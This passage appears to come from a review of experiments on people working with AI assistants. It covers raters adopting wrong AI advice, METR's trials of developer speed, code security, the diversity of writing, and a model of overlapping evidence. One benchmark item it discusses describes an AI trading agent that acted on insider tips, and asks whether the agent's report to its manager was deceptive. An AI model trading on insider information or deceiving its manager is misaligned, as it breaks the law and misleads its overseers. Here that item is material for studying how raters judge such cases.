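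By these totals, the team with the sub-questions narrowly achieved synergy, since its 64.5% beats both the unaided raters and Gemini. But the raters, whose job is to catch Gemini's errors, corrected about 40% fewer of them than they did without help. Unaided raters missed about 10 in 100 detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 15 with the sub-questions and 19 with the list.

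Shi and colleagues call the comparisons between conditions observational because they collected the conditions in separate online studies, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned. On the household-robot items, for instance, 11 people gave all the unaided answers and 43 others worked with the sub-questions, so one group may already have been better at the task.

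The assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers. Less able raters should do worse in both cases, so a difference in skill does not convincingly explain the main pattern. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers classified each item by an answer the model had given separately, not by the advice the rater saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web for that separate answer but not when it advised raters. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with the list.

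### How the wrong answers got through

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% of the time when judging replies. The list was meant to make errors easier to spot by showing alternatives, but picking at random from its three or fewer answers would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons probably persuaded them.

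In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider. It mentioned the tips in its report to its manager, and the reference answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters agreed. The three raters with the list all called the report deceptive, after reading Sonnet's argument that the agent was trying to hide the real basis for the trade. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they apparently had doubts but followed the AI anyway. Warning such raters that the AI can be wrong might not help much if they already suspect it.

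Raters could also go wrong when Gemini was right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose year of birth fitted several clues. Gemini had worked out the right name, but the interface showed raters only its sub-questions, some with answers and some blank. Each of the three raters started from a different sub-answer and arrived at a different wrong director. They never saw Gemini's conclusion, so their mistake was neither accepting a wrong final answer nor rejecting a right one. The researchers picked this item from those where help had changed the raters' accuracy most, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

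On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the sub-questions, and in 86.5% of the sessions it left no blanks for the rater to answer, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work rather than dividing the questions with it.

### Why choosing between person and AI added so little

On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right without help and Sonnet was wrong. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, so a perfect choice between its answers and theirs would have scored 78.0%. On the items set aside for testing, a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's. The two models tended to make the same mistakes. People correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have accepted.

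Shi and colleagues then tried to capture this gain with rules that could work without hindsight. One rule took the more confident answer. Another asked a person only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used both confidence levels to predict who was right. The researchers tested the rules on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

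Some combinations did improve the score. Across all the test items, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided people scored 68.0%. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and perfect choices would have scored 79.1%, so the rule achieved about a twelfth of the possible improvement.

The confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to support the proposal to split work by the AI's confidence. On the AUC scale, where guessing scores 0.5, Sonnet's stated confidence reached 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and agreement among the human raters 0.64. Calibrating the scores did not solve this. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which cases to hand over.

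The researchers also measured confidence by asking the model the same question five times and counting how often it gave the same answer. This measure can miss mistakes that the model repeats. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule did not use 39 correct human refusals. With Gemini, the rule that predicted who was right always chose the AI, so it used none of the 418 corrections people could have made.

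Perfect choice outscores these rules partly because it gets credit for lucky guesses. If two people answer yes/no questions by flipping coins, each scores 50% on average, but picking the correct answer whenever either of them gives it would score 75%, a gain that no rule could capture. It is unclear how much of the 12.7% came from luck and how much from knowledge that the model lacked. A rule that sorts cases can work where confidence is more informative, as it did in the image-classification experiment by Hemmer and colleagues.

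Showing people the AI's advice also makes them less useful as a second source. When the rule could choose between Sonnet and a single rater, the combination was 7.2 points less accurate on Sonnet's errors if the rater had seen the list. On the trading agent's report, for example, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for the threshold rule to send the item to a person. Unaided raters would have corrected the error, but raters who had seen Sonnet's answers would have repeated it.

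## Whether coding and writing show the same losses

AI assistance can slow a programmer down or make a group of writers' work less varied, even when no one gives a wrong answer. In the pooled experiments, combining people and AI worked better for creating things than for making decisions, so losses in coding and writing look like exceptions. Some of these losses may also no longer occur, because coding tools in particular have improved very quickly.

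### Programmers who were slower but felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, supplied 246 real tasks such as bug fixes and new features. The tasks came from large, mature projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

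The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The estimated effect was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate corrects for that.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers' average forecast implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI, and their estimate after the study implied 80. The measured result was 119. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, which implied 61 and 62 minutes. The developers were fairly good at judging tasks in general, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the effect of AI even after many hours of using it.

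This is impairment, measured by time. The trial had no comparable score for the AI alone. Early evaluations suggested that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of such a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects required, so the AI alone would often have failed by the projects' standards.

Permission to use AI slowed the developers down even though they were free to ignore it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to evidence that takes no time or effort to obtain. Writing a prompt and reading the reply takes time, which is what the trial measured. A developer who knew how much time AI really took would use it only where it made her faster, but one who thinks it saves her a fifth of her time will also use it where it doesn't.

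Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other nine. The five likely causes are:

- The developers expected too much of the AI.
- They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, which made the AI perform worse.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.
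- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

Screen recordings support part of this account. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output, checking it, or doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. The slowdown was also larger on tasks the developers knew well, as one would expect if the AI's suggestions helped little when someone already understood the code.

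These explanations are tentative, because sixteen developers are too few to test 20 causes separately, and Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. They could not rule out that some developers accepted slower work because it was easier, since several said that working with AI took less effort. If so, those developers might not consider themselves worse off. But the developers believed that AI was also saving them time, so most cannot have made that choice knowingly.

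The trial offers little sign that the extra time improved the developers' work. They wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI. But dealing with reviewers' requests for changes took about as much time in both conditions, and the quality of the submitted code looked similar.

Earlier experiments had mostly found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation*, a 2026 review of AI in software engineering, cites a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an assistant. It also cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers at large companies, who completed 26% more tasks with AI, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

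Becker and colleagues object that the JavaScript task, a very basic web server, probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. Counting completed tasks can also mislead, because people can split the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The results may still all be correct, because a newcomer building something small can gain from the same tool that slows down an expert working in a million lines of familiar code.

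### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
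| Second trial, returning from the first (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR also considers them unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study rather than risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part.

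Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts her total from 100 hours to 80. If she submits only those six, because she would not mind doing them by hand, the experiment shows no effect and misses the 20 hours AI saves her.

The developers also did not always finish the tasks that the coin flip assigned to them without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make unaided work look faster than it was. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken.

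METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. That part of the problem is fixable, but the rest will probably get worse as tools improve, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing from the data. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

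The 19% slowdown therefore describes 16 experts working on familiar code with early-2025 models, not programmers using present tools. The gap between their actual and perceived speed may outlast the slowdown, because a programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

### Correct code and secure code

Programming studies seldom provide all three scores needed to test for synergy, but *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does. It tested 45 experienced programmers with and without a coding assistant, and five language models without human help. The programmers solved 18.9% of their tasks alone and 31.1% with the assistant, while the models alone solved 0.7%.

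This is a clear case of synergy, but the researchers designed the tasks to produce it. They kept a type of task only if a widely used commercial model solved at most 5% of its examples and each leading model they tried solved at most 10%. To make the tasks hard for the AI, they used vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They also added repetitive work and a time-sensitive score, which put unaided programmers at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that a person and an AI can together solve problems that neither can usually solve alone, but not how often such problems occur at work.

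The consulting experiment with GPT-4 also used a task that researchers expected the model to fail, and there the assistance made people perform worse. The programming results may differ because the AI could still do the repetitive parts of those tasks well, and because programmers can run code and see whether it fails. A consultant has no equally quick way to test a plausible recommendation.

Running the code is less helpful for finding security flaws, because insecure code usually works. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people with an early OpenAI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant was far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Later evidence is more mixed. A June 2026 review,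 *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, describes a randomised trial in which novices with an AI assistant wrote code that worked slightly better and was no less secure. It also cites work that found more vulnerabilities in code from ChatGPT than in code written by people.

Recent studies of agents in real software projects are more favorable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code written by five autonomous agents with code written by people. Overall, the agents' code had fewer "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than people's code. The agents differed widely in how often their changes were reversed. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as changes by people, and changes by Cognition's Devin 1.3 times as often.

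This comparison is observational, so the agents may have received easier work. Reversal rates also cover only changes that a project had already accepted, so they are weak evidence of how many bad changes the agents proposed. They depend, too, on how carefully people reviewed the changes.

Acceptance rates are ambiguous in the same way as the radiologists' agreement with their AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 contributions written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The contributions may have been good, or the maintainers may have approved them too easily. Developers' accounts of their own habits can't settle this either. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced developers who used agents said that they cared about correct and readable code as well as speed. But the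 developers in METR's first trial were just as experienced, and they misjudged whether AI had made them faster, which is simpler to judge than whether code is secure.

Some users don't review the agent's code at all. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that an agent may now deliver an entire web application, including its login system and the outside software it relies on, without anyone reading the code. In its experiment, two agents each built 100 applications with security instructions and 100 without. This design can compare agents and instructions, but it included no human programmers, so it cannot show whether a person would have made the applications safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare unaided programmers, programmers with agents, and agents alone on the same applications. This would also show whether human review of the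 agent's code is worth the effort.

### Judging a text that has no right answer

An advertisement or a short story can succeed in several ways, and readers may disagree about whether it does, whereas a missed tumour or a broken login is an error no matter who judges it. Researchers therefore evaluate writing by asking people to rate texts, counting how many readers click on an advertisement, or measuring how much texts differ from each other. A team can do better on one measure and worse on another.

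Overreliance is also hard to define in writing because there is no right answer. In diagnosis, it can mean following the AI when it is wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* instead measures how closely a person's text resembles the AI's in several respects. Close resemblance shows that the AI influenced the writer, but not that it harmed her work. A writer loses nothing by keeping a good sentence from the AI, but she may lose a lot by adopting a dull idea and putting it entirely in her own words, even though the resemblance is weaker.

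On most measures, AI helps people write. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which AI cut the time for mid-level professional writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Advertising is one of the clearest exceptions.

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertisements. Some worked without AI, some had a language model write a draft as a "ghostwriter", and some had it comment on their own writing as a "sounding board". Chen and Chan judged the advertisements by how often people on social media clicked on them.

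*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) discusses an experiment in which non-experts who used an AI model as a sounding board wrote significantly better advertisements than non-experts without AI, and caught up with the experts. Experts who used the model as a ghostwriter did significantly worse than experts without AI.

The draft impaired the experts' work. They could have discarded it and written their own, but Chen and Chan think it acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. The experiment in which people edited AI-written summaries had a similar result. In both cases, the people seem to have been better than the model at the start, so a draft could hurt their work more than help it.

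When the model is used as a sounding board, the writer produces the first draft, which may protect an expert's own ideas. It can also give a novice knowledge she lacks. The non-experts' advertisements became more similar in meaning to the experts', which suggests that they learned standard techniques from the model. This convergence could also make advertisements less varied overall.

The model used in these experiments dates from the early ChatGPT period. A stronger model used as a ghostwriter might produce drafts as good as the experts' own. Anchoring on those drafts would no longer lower the quality of each advertisement, but it could still make the experts' work more alike.

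### One partner replaced by an AI

In a larger advertising study, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as the person. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. Ju and Aral collected ratings of them and then ran advertisements from the study on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

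Teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker. These teams had one worker and human pairs had two, so a human pair still produced about a third more in total. The AI teams wrote better text, but the human pairs chose or made better images. In the field test, ads with better text got more clicks and were viewed for longer, and ads with better images had a lower cost per click, though the results were marginal and not statistically significant. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well on X.

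The baseline was a pair of people, not one person or an AI alone, so the experiment cannot show whether there was augmentation or synergy. Unlike the other studies, it tests the practical question of what happens when an AI takes the place of a colleague. The result on images may be the most outdated, since the agent used DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023.

The advertisements from AI teams were also more alike. People who worked with an AI edited the text directly 73% less often and delegated 17% more work than people who worked with another person. Those who delegated more had better text but less varied advertisements. People who gave the AI more task-focused messages, such as instructions and plans, produced better advertisements without the loss of variety. Ju and Aral assigned only the partner at random, so the messages may not have caused the improvement. People who write clear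 instructions may also have better ideas, whoever they work with.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser found a similar conflict in fiction. Writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were more similar to one another, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose ten people each write a story. Without AI, they come up with ten different plots, and readers rate the stories 4 out of 7 on average. With AI help, the average rises to 5, but four of the writers use the same plot, so there are only seven different plots. Every writer may have improved her own story, and someone who reads only one story is better off. But an editor who wants ten different stories for a collection is worse off, and so is someone who reads all ten.

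An experiment that scores each text separately will miss this loss, because variety depends on how the texts differ from one another. A writer who adopts the AI's plot also has little reason to care, especially if she never sees the other stories. Her own rating goes up, and the repetition mostly harms other people.

Li and colleagues measured both sides of this conflict and included stories written by AI alone. Each story passed through a chain of contributors. The first planned it, the second wrote a draft, and the others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains used only people, and some used only separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo. In others, a person took one of the four roles and the AI took the rest. The data cover 333 participants and 427 versions of stories. Another 227 people rated the versions for creativity on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written them.

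To measure variety, the researchers turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the others written from the same prompt under the same conditions:

diversity of a story = 1 − average similarity to the other stories

Stories written entirely by the AI scored 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for those written entirely by people. The human stories scored higher for diversity, as the table shows. The first and last rows are averages over all versions of a story, and the other rows are for the final version.

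| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| The revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The first draft | 0.28 |
| The reviews | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

A low score means overlap like that between two of the AI chains, which were given the same prompt and both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. A person who rated one of these stories would usually not have seen the other, so the shared plot could not lower either one's rating.

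Having people plan the stories closed roughly half of the gap in diversity between the AI's stories and people's. The AI kept most of their plans, and its revisions removed only a little of the variety. Another AI's analysis of the edits helps explain this. It found that GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded or elaborated what was there, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the plot. Human reviewers added almost no variety, probably because the AI that revised the story used little of their advice.

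None of the four kinds of mixed chain scored significantly higher or lower for creativity than the AI alone, so the experiment does not demonstrate synergy in creativity. Li and colleagues conclude that human revisers lower a story's creativity. The revisers' final versions had the lowest average score, 4.54, but the differences between the mixed chains were not statistically significant. With fewer than 25 complete chains of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

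Which role a person should take depends on how much variety is worth. Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and combined them:

value = u × diversity + (1 − u) × creativity

The weight on diversity, u, ranges from 0 to 1. Human reviewers gave the best result when u was below about 0.2, human planners when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and human revisers when it was above 0.5. Having a person write only the first draft was never best. This calculation compares only the four places to put one person and leaves out all-human and all-AI chains, so it does not show that a mixed chain is better than either.

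The experiment's results also apply more to chains of strangers than to a novelist working with an assistant. Each participant saw the story once, for up to 20 minutes, and non-experts rated the results. An author who plans, writes and revises her own book can keep an unusual idea at every stage.

### What better tools change

Newer models have probably reduced the loss of time in coding, though few recent experiments include people without AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), avoids the problem of withheld tasks by having everyone do the same task, making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone had an AI, so the pilot doesn't show how either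 model compares with no assistant.

METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The estimated speedup is hard to reconcile with a general 19% slowdown, but individual programmers could still lose time on particular tasks.

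Programmers' own reports are less useful. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick to do but matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher would otherwise have viewed more simply. The dashboard might have taken days to build by hand, so the speed-up is real, but the researcher would not have built it without AI.

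Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. They could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

As agents learn to finish whole tasks, the AI alone becomes a more important baseline than the person alone. In early 2025, a developer still had to add the tests and documentation that an agent left out. If an agent now does all of this, a team can be much faster than the developer alone and still do worse than the agent alone, for example because the developer rewrites good code. Few studies could detect this, since most compare developers with AI to developers without it, or one AI tool to another.

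The loss of variety may be harder to remove, because it happens when many people use the same few models, and a better model gives them more reason to accept its ideas. Newer models may write more varied stories than GPT-4 Turbo, but Li and colleagues cite research in which collections of AI texts stayed less varied than human ones even when researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety. A publisher or advertiser who values variety would have to measure it across the whole collection, and could ask people to write their own plans before using the AI.

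## Why a more accurate assistant can lower the team's accuracy

Better tools have probably reduced the time programmers lose to AI, but other losses may persist as models improve. An AI can become more accurate by getting better at things the person already knows. If she counts that shared evidence twice, the team may gain nothing or even get worse.

An example by Amin and colleagues shows that the value of an AI's opinion depends on whether its evidence is separate from the doctor's. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83% if the doctor and the AI relied on separate evidence, but the probability stays at 6.5% if the AI merely reacted to what the doctor had already seen.

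### Evidence, overlap and trust

Kong and colleagues model this idea with a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. Evidence comes in many small pieces, which they call cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share some.

In the model, each cue has a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the cue is if the answer is yes than if it is no. A positive value favours yes and a negative value favours no. The log-likelihood ratios of separate cues add, so the person's evidence totals ℓ_H and the AI's totals ℓ_A.

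Some cues mislead, so the totals vary from case to case. When the answer is yes, ℓ_H follows a bell curve with mean τ_H and variance 2τ_H. When the answer is no, the mean is −τ_H. The number τ_H is the person's *capability*, and τ_A is the AI's. Either of them, working alone, picks the answer that its total favours and is right with probability

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ / 2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A capability of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing.

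The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. After hearing from the AI, she answers yes if a weighted sum of the two totals, w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A, is positive. The best weights are

w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

A person can depart from these weights in two ways. Her *awareness* of the overlap ranges from 1 if she sees all of it to 0 if she treats the two totals as independent. Her *trust*, β, multiplies the weight she gives the AI, so 1 is normal trust and 2 is double. Someone with no awareness of the overlap uses w_H = 1 and w_A = β, no matter how much evidence is shared.

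The team's accuracy is then

team accuracy = Φ(M / √V)

M = w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A

V = 2(w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2w_Hw_Aλτ_A)

M is how strongly the combined evidence favours the right answer on average, and V is its variance. The first term of V comes from noise in the person's evidence, the second from noise in the AI's, and the third from double counting the cues they share. A misleading cue that both have pushes both totals in the same wrong direction, so their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The third term is zero if they have no cues in common.

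### A weak AI that repeats what the person knows

Suppose the person has a capability of 1.4, the AI has a capability of 0.5, and the person already knows 80% of the AI's evidence. Alone, she is right 79.9% of the time and the AI is right 69.1% of the time. If she ignores the overlap and trusts the AI normally, M is 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 and V is 2 × (1.4 + 0.5 + 0.8) = 5.4, so the team is right 79.3% of the time.

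| How the person uses the AI | Weight on the AI, relative to her own evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 79.9% |
| As well as possible | 0.28 | 80.1% |
| Ignores the overlap, normal trust | 1 | 79.3% |
| Ignores the overlap, double trust | 2 | 77.6% |

Even ideal use of this AI adds only about 0.2 points. The AI lowered the person's accuracy by half a point, but she would not notice, because she believes that the third term of V is zero. Without that term the formula gives 83.5%, so she would think the AI had raised her accuracy by nearly four points.

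The team loses accuracy because she counts the evidence unevenly. Of the AI's capability of 0.5, 0.4 comes from cues she already has and 0.1 from new ones. When she adds the AI's total to her own, the shared cues count twice, while her private cues and the AI's new ones count once. Counting every cue twice would not change a yes/no answer with even odds, because the answer depends only on which side the total favors. If the AI told her which cues were new, she could count each cue once and reach 80.7% accuracy, better than any weighting of the two totals.

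In the next table, the AI improves while the person and the overlap stay the same. The third column assumes she ignores the overlap and has normal trust.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Best use of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.10 | 58.8% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| 0.32 | 65.5% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.84 | 74.2% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| 1.20 | 78.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
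| 1.63 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| 1.75 | 82.5% | 81.9% | 82.5% |

If an organisation replaces an AI that is right 58.8% of the time with one that is right 65.5% of the time, the team's accuracy falls slightly. Every further improvement in the AI helps, but the AI has to reach about 74% on its own before the team regains the person's original accuracy. With double trust, the team's accuracy falls further, to 77.3%.

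The first stretch is harmful because a weak AI adds more noise than signal. For a person who ignores the overlap, accuracy starts to fall as soon as she gets a weak AI if

λ > 1 − β/2

At normal trust, this means that she must already have more than half of the AI's evidence. Later, the new evidence accumulates, and she counts so much of her own evidence twice that the cues become better balanced again.

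In this model, a more accurate AI lowers the team's accuracy only while the AI is much weaker than the person. MIT's press release about the research, carried in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, makes the broader claim that, with a lot of overlap and neglect, performance suffers more if the AI is more capable. In the example, that is true only up to a capability of 0.32.

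### Where the team, the person or the AI does best

For someone who ignores the overlap, Kong and colleagues derive the two points at which the ranking changes. The team overtakes the person when the AI's capability passes

(β + 2λ − 2) / β × τ_H

and the AI overtakes the team when its capability passes

(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ) × τ_H

In the example, these points are 0.84 and 1.63. Below 0.84, the person should work alone. Between 0.84 and 1.63 the team does best, and above 1.63 the AI alone does best. If the first formula gives a negative number, no AI is too weak to help, so there is no region of impairment. More overlap raises the first threshold and lowers the second, so the range in which the team does best shrinks from both sides and disappears at complete overlap. Kong and colleagues also use these regions to derive a rule for when to withhold the AI's evidence.

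The AI must eventually overtake this person if their cues overlap at all. At a capability of 1.75, the AI has every cue she has, plus some of its own. She would do best to copy its answer, but she still adds her own total to the AI's, so she counts her cues twice.

Kong and colleagues keep the overlap fixed as the AI becomes more capable. They justify this by supposing that an AI improves by picking up more cues at random from one pool. If the person has 80% of the cues in the pool, she will already have about 80% of the cues the AI picks up, however many it picks up. Amin and colleagues add that the overlap can change if the AI gains a new source, such as a sensor, or if the person turns her attention elsewhere. A hospital would lower the overlap by giving its AI access to laboratory results the radiologist never opens. Lowering the overlap helps the team more reliably than making the AI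 better at reading the same scan.

Distrust can protect a person who double-counts. In the example, a trust of 0.28 gives exactly the best weighting, so someone who has no idea that the evidence overlaps, but who discounts the AI heavily, does as well as someone who understands the overlap perfectly. Any trust below 0.4 removes the impairment region altogether. It follows from the weights above that the best trust for a person who ignores the overlap is

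best trust = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A)

The best level of trust rises from 0.28 to 0.64 when the AI's capability reaches 1.2. It is 1 when the AI is as good as the person and above 1 when the AI is better. A general warning to trust AI less would therefore help this person with a weak AI and hurt her with a strong one. Lower trust also means that the AI starts to outperform the team sooner, when it is right 80.8% of the time at a trust of 0.28, instead of 81.7%.

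The press release also states that a team with high overlap and neglect does worse than both the person and the AI would alone. In the model, this cannot happen when the two answers are equally likely, because the team always does at least as well as its weaker member. It can happen when one answer is more common. Suppose the AI has exactly the same evidence as the person, both have a capability of 1.4, and 20% of patients have the disease. Kong and colleagues' formula for uneven odds gives each an accuracy of 86.2% alone, but the team an accuracy of only 84.8%. The team does worse because the person counts the same evidence twice and so gives it too much weight relative to how rare the disease is. The same result is possible in the earlier model by Amin and colleagues, in which the person estimates a quantity and large errors are penalized more heavily. Since most diseases that doctors screen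 for are rare, the case with uneven odds may matter more in medicine.

### Two chatbots and 315 workers

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned questions from a standard multiple-choice exam for language models into conversations. The data cover 7,336 conversations, two chatbots, and 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that a chatbot's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people would be with its help.

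Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the 643 workers in the public data. For each pair, a worker answered alone and rated their confidence, then talked to a chatbot and answered again. Each worker used either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. This 21-point gain may be larger than people would get in ordinary use, because the analysis excludes the roughly one quarter of conversations in which the chatbot never chose one of the options.

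| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Pairs of answers | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| AI wrong, person's final answer right | 51 | 74 |
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 89 | 66 |

Workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while those with Llama did about as well as Llama alone (79.5% and 78.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant). People responded to the two chatbots in much the same way. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in gains to how often each chatbot was right, although the confidence interval is wide (68% to 148%).

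Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285, which means that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. A second method gave 0.254. But they measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the chatbot got the same question right in up to 50 separate attempts. The workers didn't see that figure. They saw only one conversation, in which a chatbot that is right half the time may sound as sure as one that is always right. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore reflect that workers couldn't tell which answers deserved trust.

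Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. When the two answers differed, real workers chose GPT-4o's 70% of the time and the rule chose it 92% of the time. The rule scored 87.7%, 2.6 points better than the workers but slightly worse than copying GPT-4o every time. With Llama, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read Llama's reasoning, which probably helped them catch some of its errors.

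The data provide little evidence about the part of the model that predicts impairment. With a trust of 0.285, the overlap would have to exceed 0.86 before a weak AI could make people perform worse. The estimates are much lower, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama by one method, and 0.48 and 0.37 by the other. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method, which measures overlap more directly, but the two methods give opposite results for which chatbot overlapped more with the workers. By the preferred method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

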